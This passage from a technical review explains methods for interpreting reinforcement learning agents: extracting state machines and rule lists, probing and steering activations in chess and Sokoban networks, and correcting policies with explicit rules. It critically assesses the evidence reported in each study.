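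All seven Atari policies that Danesh and colleagues studied became open-loop after pruning, with no loss of score. One Pong machine had a single decision point, reached once per round, where it entered one of three loops. Its choice depended on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A saliency map for the choice had highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, as one might expect if the decision were tactical. With only one loop left, the machine still scored 21.

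The researchers repeated the analysis with R2D2, a stronger training method, whose Seaquest agent scored about 381,000, compared with 2,580 for the first agent. Its policy also became open-loop after pruning, so the result was not limited to weak players.

In the control tasks, by contrast, starting positions vary, so a fixed sequence of actions would fail. The pruned CartPole machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, depending on the pole's speed and angle. The LunarLander machine kept 184 decision points, too many to describe concisely, but distance to the ground was usually the most important input.

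The evidence doesn't establish that the Atari agents play from memory and ignore the screen. Danesh and colleagues note that these versions of the games are deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that wins once will always win, though a network needn't learn such a sequence. But a decision point can appear only if the machine returns to the same state and then receives a different observation. If an agent always plays the same game and the machine never returns to any of its 1,274 states, it will have no decision points even if the network uses every frame. Pruning edits the machine's transition table, so it shows that the score doesn't depend on the branches, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the screen. Giving the network the wrong frames would test that directly.

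The same problem affects the earlier claim that Pong needs no memory. If every episode of the lamp task had the same flashes at the same times, and the agent could see a clock, a rule mapping clock time to button would fit its behaviour without memory. A memorised sequence of presses would also fit, without the lamp or the clock. Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had about as many observations as states, which suggests that most states occurred with their own observation. Most of the roughly 140,000 cells in the transition table would then be empty. The minimisation algorithm can fill empty cells in whatever way makes the machine smallest, so the memoryless pattern may come more from the algorithm than from the network.

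Empty cells may also explain why the minimal LunarLander machines scored 165 and 147, when the larger machines they were supposed to match scored 180.4 and 204.9. In a task with random variation, the machine will encounter unrecorded combinations. When Danesh and colleagues tried the method on Atari games with randomness, different episodes went through mostly different states, and it often produced no readable machine. They suggest that either the extraction needs improving or the networks store many separate routines.

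### Small machines for large tasks

More recent work has mostly extracted machines to verify them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) trains recurrent policies for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state, then fits a finite-state controller to each policy's recorded behaviour by training a student network. The student chooses directly among a fixed number of memory states. Rounding every unit separately would make the number of possible states grow exponentially with the number of units: 64 units with three values each allow about $3\times10^{30}$ states. The method also allows random transitions, and it fills in the controller's whole table by running the student on every pairing of memory state and observation.

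Three memory states were enough for the controllers in all seven standard tasks. In the largest, a drone task with 520,000 environment states, the network reached the target with an estimated probability of 0.61 and the controller with a probability of 0.58. The controller's probability is exact because standard software can compute it from the controller and the known model of the task. A leading planning program reached 0.40 in the same time, half an hour, but it beat the controllers on one of the smaller tasks.

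These controllers are harder to read than one would expect from three states, because they choose each action from both the memory state and the current observation, whereas a Moore machine uses only the state. One task has 158,000 observations, so the table for a three-state controller could have up to 474,000 entries.

Three states also aren't always enough. Hudák and colleagues trained some policies to handle thousands of variants of a task at once. In one case, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. A version of the student with continuous memory matched the network, so the limit on memory caused the gap. Some kinds of memory, such as the plans that researchers have found in recurrent agents playing the puzzle game Sokoban, may be hard to reduce to a short list of states.

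*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) chooses the states differently, starting with one and adding more when a counterexample shows that the machine is too simple. Inala and colleagues skipped extraction in 2020. They trained a teacher and a state machine together and kept the teacher close to behaviour that the machine could express, as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains.

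A proof about an extracted machine, like a proof about an extracted tree, does not automatically apply to the original neural network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that its extracted controllers are equivalent to the intended ones, but extending those proofs to the neural controllers requires additional conditions. The paper also points out that any recurrent controller running at fixed numerical precision is already a finite-state machine, so the difficulty is finding one small enough to use.

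If the right machine is known in advance, researchers can look for its state in the network's memory. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) does this with a linear probe, which identified the current state of the task's machine with over 99% accuracy for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% accuracy on average in a grid task. The probe read the memory of a network that makes predictions for the agent, not the network that chooses its actions.

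Transformers don't carry a single memory vector from step to step, since they can look back over the earlier text. For agents built on large language models, which are mostly transformers, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts the machine from logs of messages and tool calls rather than from the network. The method merges all points in the logs that follow the same type of event, such as a search or an edit, so the machine has one state per event type plus a starting state. On twelve datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

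The machines are small because of the merging rule, so their size is not evidence about the agents' memory. If the lamp agent's log included readings as well as button presses, every dark reading would lead to the same state and the machine would no longer record the colour. Such machines can still be useful for monitoring. Features based on them helped predict which runs would fail, with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

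Cho and colleagues also built a single machine from the logs of four language models, and it could replay each model's logs. They take this as evidence that the tools and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. But a machine that includes the steps each model takes would replay all the logs even if the models behaved quite differently, so the result only weakly supports their claim.

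## Finding concepts and plans in a network's activations

Researchers can search a network's activations for one piece of knowledge at a time instead of fitting a second policy to the network. For example, they can look for whether the agent has the key or which route it will take to the door. These findings describe the network's own computation, and researchers can test them by changing that computation and watching what the agent does.

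### How a probe works

For each input, every unit in a network outputs a number, its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector $z$. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot z+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

To train a probe for "has the key", a researcher runs the agent, records $z$ in many states and checks the game to label each state by whether the agent has the key. Training then adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, but not the agent's network, until $p$ is close to 1 in the states with the key and close to 0 in the others.

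Suppose a layer has three units, and training the probe gives $w=(2,-1,0)$ and $b=-0.5$. If the activations are $(1.2,\,0.3,\,5)$, the total is $2.4-0.3-0.5=1.6$, and the estimated probability that the agent has the key is $\sigma(1.6)\approx0.83$. A probe for a quantity, such as the distance to the door, leaves out $\sigma$.

Researchers keep probes simple for a reason. A network can only rearrange or lose the information in its input, so a powerful enough probe could often compute a concept from a layer's activations even if the network hadn't. A linear probe can do little more than detect concepts the network has already computed.

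Even a linear probe does some learning of its own, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If the screen shows a key icon whenever the agent holds the key, that probe will do well too, and success in a later layer is then no evidence that the network has computed whether the agent holds the key. Another control replaces the labels with random numbers, which the probe should fail to predict in new states.

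### Why reading a concept is not enough

A concept can be readable from activations that the network doesn't use. Suppose two units are both 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. The rest of the network makes the agent open the door if the first unit is above 0.5, and doesn't use the second. A probe that reads only the second unit is right every time, so its training wouldn't make it use the first instead.

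A researcher can reveal the mistake by changing the units' values. When the agent has the key, both units are 1. Setting the second to 0 changes the probe's output to "no key", but the agent still opens the door. Setting the first to 0 stops the agent from opening it.

In a real network, researchers push the whole activation vector along the probe's weights. If the probe's score for an answer $k$ is $w_k\cdot z$, then adding $w_k$ to the activations raises that score by

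$$w_k\cdot(z+w_k)-w_k\cdot z=\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

If the network reads the concept from the same direction, the agent's behaviour should change to match. This applies the second section's test for causal faithfulness to the activations instead of the game.

Neither outcome is conclusive. If the push has no effect, the probe may have found a by-product while the network stores the concept elsewhere. A change in behaviour may only mean that the push disrupted the agent, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change what it does. Researchers therefore compare the result with a push of the same length in a random direction. The evidence is also stronger if the agent goes on to do something specific and competent than if it merely stops what it was doing.

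### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a search through possible continuations with a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network without the search. They needed concepts that a computer could label, and took many from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation adds up scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

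The main part of the network has 20 blocks, each with 16,384 activations. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, block and saved stage of training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts that are quantities, they chose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\big)$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$. The term $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Penalising it sets most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The researchers then measured accuracy on new positions with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

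Probes could barely read Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero's activations during the first 16,000 of a million training steps. By 64,000 steps, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from about the tenth block onward, and it levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts started to become readable at about 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred openings were also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. Comparing training stages is a useful control because the probes and positions stay the same and only AlphaZero's network changes.

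Concepts also differ in where they appear. The opponent's checkmate threats become easier to read in later blocks, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without any search. Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance are easiest to read in an early block and become much harder to read after it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards this information after using it or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, are hard to read in any block.

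*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Probes could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations. A more ordinary explanation may be that once the network has used a concept, there is no benefit in keeping it in a form that probes can read.

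A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula doesn't need to account for captures in progress because its search plays them out first, but AlphaZero's network does.

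The study doesn't test whether AlphaZero uses any of these concepts to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues note that probing measures correlation and that the network may contain something merely correlated with a human concept. They also say that no $r^2$ threshold guarantees that a concept is present. A low score could mean that the information is missing, that it is spread over too many units for a sparse probe to capture, or that the network evaluates threats differently from Stockfish.

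Changing the board to test a concept is difficult because changing one chess concept often changes others. Suppose Black's queen is pinned, shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so one can't change whether the queen can be captured without also changing whether the king is in check. Changing the activations avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

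### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that chess players don't yet have, using its search to supply the labels. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many lines of play, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separates the preferred line from a rejected one:

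$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ contains those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the two sets of activations differ by $(0.5,\,0,\,-0.1)$. The solution is $v=(2,0,0)$, which uses only the first unit. Using only the third unit would take a weight of −10, which is too large to be the minimum. The real problem includes conditions from several rejected lines that branch off at different points, which leaves fewer possible directions. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

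A direction that separates a few lines of play may still be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions in which the concept applied and trained another network on AlphaZero's moves there. They kept the concept only if this helped the second network to play other positions of the same kind.
- **Novelty.** They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if it contained information specific to the activations from AlphaZero's games.

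*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter a further 27.1%. If the second figure is a share of the remaining candidates, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

The surviving concepts have no names, so the researchers taught them through examples. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers say this was the only plan that kept White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

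Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first tried to solve positions of this kind, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions than before. The published paper states only that the results "suggest an improvement". The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

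A study of four people can show that such teaching is possible, but not how well it works. Chance alone could produce large changes in a single player's score. Suppose a player tries twelve positions before the lesson and twelve after it, and has a one-in-three chance of finding AlphaZero's move in each, with or without teaching. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. If each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would do better one time in sixteen.

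The study also had no control group of untaught players, so practice or slightly easier positions could explain part of the gain. The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts they were taught. After seeing several examples in which AlphaZero avoids the obvious attack, a world-class player might start looking for quiet moves. The researchers could have checked for this by teaching some players with examples of one concept and testing them on another.

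A concept may also pass the novelty filter without being new to grandmasters. The filter compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to play it. A familiar idea would still be worth teaching if the network applies it in unfamiliar positions, and Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often does this.

### Plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

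In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. Programs that plan usually have a model of the environment in which they can try out moves. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no such model and learns from reward alone. Yet it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect if it were planning.

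In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plans in its memory. This memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates it three times before every move. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. Neither concept is visible on the board, because both depend on the agent's future moves.

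A probe that received only the 32 numbers for a square, and so had just 160 weights for five possible answers, far outperformed similar probes that received the board itself. Including the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores the information for a square at that square. When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as the extra computation proceeded.

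They then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To redirect it, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to a single square at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the percentage of interventions that succeeded on 200 levels of each kind.

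| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. The intervention is convincing because it changed the agent's behaviour in a specific way and the agent still acted competently.

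However, the random directions did surprisingly well for the agent's route in layer 3. They averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five worked more than half the time. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. The box results for layer 3 are better evidence, because random directions hardly ever worked there.

Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through its first 50 million training steps. The probes became accurate around the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This fits their account, but many abilities develop together during training.

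Under their definition, a planning agent must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this is mostly examples in which the arrows first trace an impossible route and then change. To show that the network rejects bad plans, one has to find the mechanism that rejects them.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of that mechanism in a separately trained DRC agent without using a probe. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel contains one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many correspond to a single direction of movement. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They called the 59 channels that represent movements of the box, the agent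 or both "path channels".

The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. In a corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the process, the network first marks square 2, because the box is there, and square 5, because it is next to the target. In one round, one kernel extends the path forwards by a square, from 2 to 3, and another extends it backwards by a square, from 5 to 4, which completes the plan. Negative values at walls and targets stop the plan from extending further.

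The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. In one level, the path that grew backwards from the target went up at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. Negative values at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it, until a different turn at the junction became stronger and led to the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues made those values positive, the network kept the first path and planned to push the box through the wall. This intervention is much better evidence that the network evaluates its plans than watching the arrows change.

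If two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only one route remains active. After the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers blocked groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while blocking the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Blocking 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

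They also changed the activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and compared their channels with probes from earlier work:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
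| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest, but their scores are the least informative about planning because these channels only pass on a decision the network has already made. The agent-movement channels score low partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the action only when it isn't.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour without causing it, since they also give weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan. This is the same problem as in the two-unit example, but in a real network. However, the conclusion seems too strong for boxes, where the gap is under four points and the margins of error are over two points on each side. It is also hard to reconcile with the high success rates that Bush and colleagues report, though they used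 a different agent and a different test. It would be fairer to say that a probe finds an imprecise version of the causal representation.

Knowing the mechanism also revealed that the path channels don't record a path's length or give longer paths lower values, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it joins up first, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

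They regard the agent as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal by internal search. The search is well documented, and they report that the main findings hold in four more training runs. Calling what guides the search a goal is harder to justify, because it amounts to connecting boxes to targets on a grid.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

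*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found something similar in a much larger network. The study examined only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that works like AlphaZero. This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that picks a move without any search. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

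The researchers wanted positions that require calculation. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In each, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They then used a technique called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the position that alters Leela's choice but has little effect on the weaker network.
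2. Run Leela on the altered position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much less likely Leela becomes to choose the correct move.

Replacing Leela's layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move will land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. This suggests that Leela considers more than the present position, since otherwise the second move's square should matter no more than other squares.

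One component in layer 12 often passes this information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. Deleting this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

These results cover only 2.5% of the original puzzles, and Leela solved every puzzle in that subset. In 83% of the subset, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

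Later work has both extended and limited the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network arrives at the right move in its middle layers but outputs a different one. It concludes that the look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. Finding an algorithm inside a network, even one that affects its output in other positions, is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do in a given position.

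### Compared with a rule list

Because a rule list covers every state, researchers can measure its return and its agreement with the network. They cannot do this with path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and their labels describe the others imperfectly. Their reconstructions of the channels from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves had a correlation of 66% with the box-movement channels and 51% with the agent-movement channels. The analysis of Leela covers even less, with one component studied in detail and a selected set of puzzles.

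On the other hand, the rule list doesn't show which of the network's weights to change, however closely it agrees with the network. Taufeeque and colleagues knew which kernels extend a path, so they could predict that strengthening those kernels would help with longer paths. They multiplied the kernels by 1.4, and an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a level on a 40×40 board. A small probe had to choose the actions, because the network's output layers only fit the original board size.

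The same methods could show whether the key-and-door network searches for a route, as Garrido-Merchán's Prolog program does. The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn to search, although its repeated updates and board-shaped memory probably make this easier. For the key-and-door network, one could train a probe to predict the next step towards the key from the activations, compare it with a probe trained on the raw input, and then change the activations to see whether the agent takes a different route.

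Extraction from behaviour also misses whatever the network computes but doesn't act on. When Leela's middle layers contain the right answer to a puzzle but later layers discard it, a rule list fitted to Leela's moves would reproduce the wrong answer and omit the right one.

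## Using explicit rules to correct and guide the agent

A rule list extracted from a network's choices contains no information beyond those choices, so it isn't obvious how giving it back to the agent could help. In the Prolog experiment, the improvement came from a source outside the network, the exact return, which every edit had to raise. Where nobody can calculate that return, the extra information has to come from another source, such as a symmetry of the task that a person knows about, or an assumption that what worked in a few situations will work in many more.

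### One rule's life in CLARION

The CLARION architecture pairs a network with explicit rules from the start of learning. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) presented it as a model of how people acquire skills. Most earlier models worked from the top down, with a person starting from instructions and practising until they became automatic. CLARION instead learns the skill first and the rules afterwards.

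At each step, a Q-learning network at the bottom level estimates the value of every action, and the top level lists the actions its rules recommend. The agent compares or combines the two, acts, and uses the result to update both levels. If an action that the network chose turns out well, the top level turns it into a rule. The rule's conditions can widen after later successes and narrow after later failures.

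Suppose a CLARION agent is learning the key-and-door task, and "success" for the action "open the door" means that the door opens. The agent first manages this in row 2 of the grid, so the new rule is very specific: if you have the key and face the door in row 2, open it. The system then counts successes and failures under this condition and under slightly different ones. A score of the kind CLARION uses is

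$$\frac{P+1}{P+N+2}$$

where $P$ is the number of successes and $N$ the number of failures. The added constants stop a single success from earning a perfect score.

| Condition for "open the door", when facing it | Successes | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key, row 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Has the key, row 2 or 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.89 |
| With or without the key, row 2 or 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.89 |
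| The same, after five more attempts without the key | 7 | 5 | 0.57 |

The second condition scores higher than the first, so the rule widens to include row 3. If the agent has never tried the door without the key, its records contain no evidence that the rule should require the key. If the rule drops that condition and the agent then pushes against the locked door five times, the rule's score falls to 0.57, and the version that requires the key scores higher again, at 0.89. The rule narrows to require the key, and the agent now has evidence for that condition.

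Widening a rule lets the agent act on seven successes as if it had seen many more, but it also produces confident mistakes, like the theory that "things balance in the middle" held by the children Karmiloff-Smith studied. The agent corrected the rule because it kept counting results after adopting it. Sun and colleagues compared CLARION with people learning to navigate a simulated minefield and found that they matched in several respects. This supports CLARION more as a model of human learning than as a way to build better agents.

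### When to switch to the rules

In *When Should Learning Agents Switch to Explicit Knowledge?*, Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner (2016) looked for the best moment for an agent to switch from acting on learned values to acting on rules extracted from them. If the agent switches too early, the rules will be wrong, and if it switches too late, there is little learning left to speed up.

They used ordinary Q-learning, with a table of values instead of a network, on two grids of 8 by 6 squares. In one, the goal is seven steps due east of the start. The other has a large area, which could be a swamp, where the agent loses 100 points per step instead of the usual one. The best route on this grid takes nine steps.

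Their algorithm considers only the best route found so far. It writes a rule for each square on the route, then more general rules that leave out one or both coordinates and average the values of the squares they cover. It removes specific rules unless they are necessary exceptions to a more general one. If the route runs straight east, the single rule "go east" replaces a table of 192 values. A nine-step detour would need exceptions for stepping around the swamp and back. The agent follows the most specific rule that fits its current square.

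Without rules, the agents took an average of about 196 runs to learn the best route reliably on the first grid and 219 on the second. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner repeated the learning process many times and varied the run at which the agent switched to its rules. Switching about 15% of the way through, or at roughly run 30, worked best. Agents that switched earlier had erratic results, especially on the swamp grid, where a hasty generalisation is more likely to mislead. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner report a clear benefit from the rules but show it only as curves of average reward.

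The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from generalising. The start, the goal and the swamp never move, so an agent could do equally well by memorising its best route and repeating it. Comparing the rule-guided agent with one that does this, or moving the start after the switch, would have separated the effect of generalising from that of memorising. The tasks also suit short rules unusually well. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner leave open the question of when an agent should abandon its rules because the environment has changed.

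In *Deduction with Induction*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a deep learning system that replaces its rules as it learns. One part of the agent chooses a subgoal, such as reaching a ladder, and another controls the movements towards it. The system extracts rules from experience during training and, whenever a rule applies, uses it to choose the subgoal. If the success rate for a subgoal rises or falls by more than a set amount, the system extracts new rules.

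One of its rules for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, is "without the key, go to the key", the same rule as in the key-and-door task. None of the methods tested there earned much in the first 200,000 steps. After that, the agent with rules learned faster than a similar agent without them. In Kangaroo, two ordinary networks did better than the agent with rules at first, and in Adventure the rules helped only early in training. These results are also reported only as curves.

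The researchers also transferred rules between games by replacing "key" with the broader concept "thing to collect", which became "apple" in Kangaroo. This helped later in training, but they chose the broader concept themselves.

### Correcting a network with symmetries

A person may know that two situations are equivalent even if the network treats them differently. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses such knowledge to test and correct trained networks with a three-stage method called LEGIBLE.

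LEGIBLE first extracts rules from 600 recorded episodes. Some rules describe when the network takes an action, and others describe when it avoids one, that is, when it gives the action the lowest estimated value. The rule learner favours inputs that seem to matter most to the network's choice. LEGIBLE discards rules that are less than 90% accurate or apply in less than 1% of cases, so the remaining rules describe the network only partially.

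The next stage generalises each rule using relations that the researchers supply. In their version of Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn. If the network avoids moving north when there is a wall to the north, it should also avoid moving east when there is a wall to the east, and so on. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, and use such relations when they don't know a program's correct output but know how it should change with the input.

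Finally, LEGIBLE runs the network with all the rules in force. If the rules that apply recommend exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that the rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest value. Suppose the network assigns a value of 14 to moving east, 12 to north, 11 to west and 9 to south, but there is a wall to the east. The new rule forbids moving east, so the agent moves north instead of wasting a step.

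If the reward is significantly higher with the rules than without them, Tappler and colleagues conclude that the network learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in equivalent ones. In Pac-Man, networks had often failed to learn the simple rule "don't move towards a wall when there is no food that way" for every direction, and had instead learned versions with extra, irrelevant conditions.

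The researchers then combined the rule families that helped, adding each one only if it raised the reward further. They ran tests on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five networks for each. The table gives average rewards for some of these levels and tasks.

| Task | Network | Network trained twice as long | Network with rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | 24% |
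| Pac-Man, original size, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 52% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |

The paper gives the largest gain as 273% or 274%, but these averages imply 303%. In Pac-Man, the rules produced gains of 20% to 52%, while doubling the training time produced almost none.

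It is less certain that the symmetries explain the improvements in the driving tasks, where the relations apply a rule about one vehicle to other vehicles and swap left and right. The researchers compared LEGIBLE's rules with random rules of similar length that used the same input values. In three of the five driving tasks, the random rules improved the reward more often. In the highway task, 14% of the random rule sets improved it, compared with 5% of LEGIBLE's. With the statistical test they used, one might expect about 5% by chance.

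These driving networks were probably so poor that many kinds of interference would help. A random rule that slowed the car down could prevent crashes even if it had nothing to do with what the network had learned. In Pac-Man, LEGIBLE's rules helped in 8–16% of cases and random rules in at most 4%, so the evidence for the symmetries is much stronger there.

A higher reward also does not necessarily show that the network fails to generalise. Each family includes the original rule, which the network may break up to 10% of the time. Enforcing that rule could raise the reward on its own, which would mean that the network is inconsistent in the familiar situation. Testing the original rule alone would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

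### Steering with a record of past rewards

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent's past decisions to improve it. The system translates numbers from a mobile network into short logical statements and records them with the agent's actions and rewards. For example, $\text{inc}(\text{users}, Q4)$ means the number of users has risen into the top quarter of its range.

SymbXRL was applied to two agents. The first divides radio capacity among three types of traffic, and SymbXRL only describes its behaviour. The second, which SymbXRL is used to steer, manages an antenna system that can serve several users at once. At each step, this second agent chooses which of seven users to serve, which gives 128 possible actions. It is rewarded for using the radio spectrum efficiently and treating users fairly. Users are grouped by their radio channels, and serving users from different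 groups together can cause interference.

Before the agent acts, the steering module looks up similar situations in the record and checks which actions the agent took and what reward each earned. If one of those actions earned more than the proposed action is expected to earn, the module replaces the proposed action with it. Suppose the agent proposes to serve half of a group. If it earned 0.6 for doing so in a similar situation but 0.8 for serving the whole group, it will now serve the whole group.

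Over ten test episodes with fast-moving users and no direct line of sight to the antenna, steering raised the median total reward by 11.76%. METIS, an earlier method based on decision trees, raised it by 0.07%. With steering, the agent more often served at least three quarters of one group and more often left another group out entirely, which would reduce interference.

The logical statements also let an operator impose a restriction. In one test, the researchers banned the agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. Deleting that user from the agent's choices lowered the reward. When the steering module instead chose recorded actions that had worked well without user 6, the total reward rose above that of the unrestricted agent. With steering, an agent trained for 68 episodes also matched an unsteered one trained for 205, saving almost 14 hours of training.

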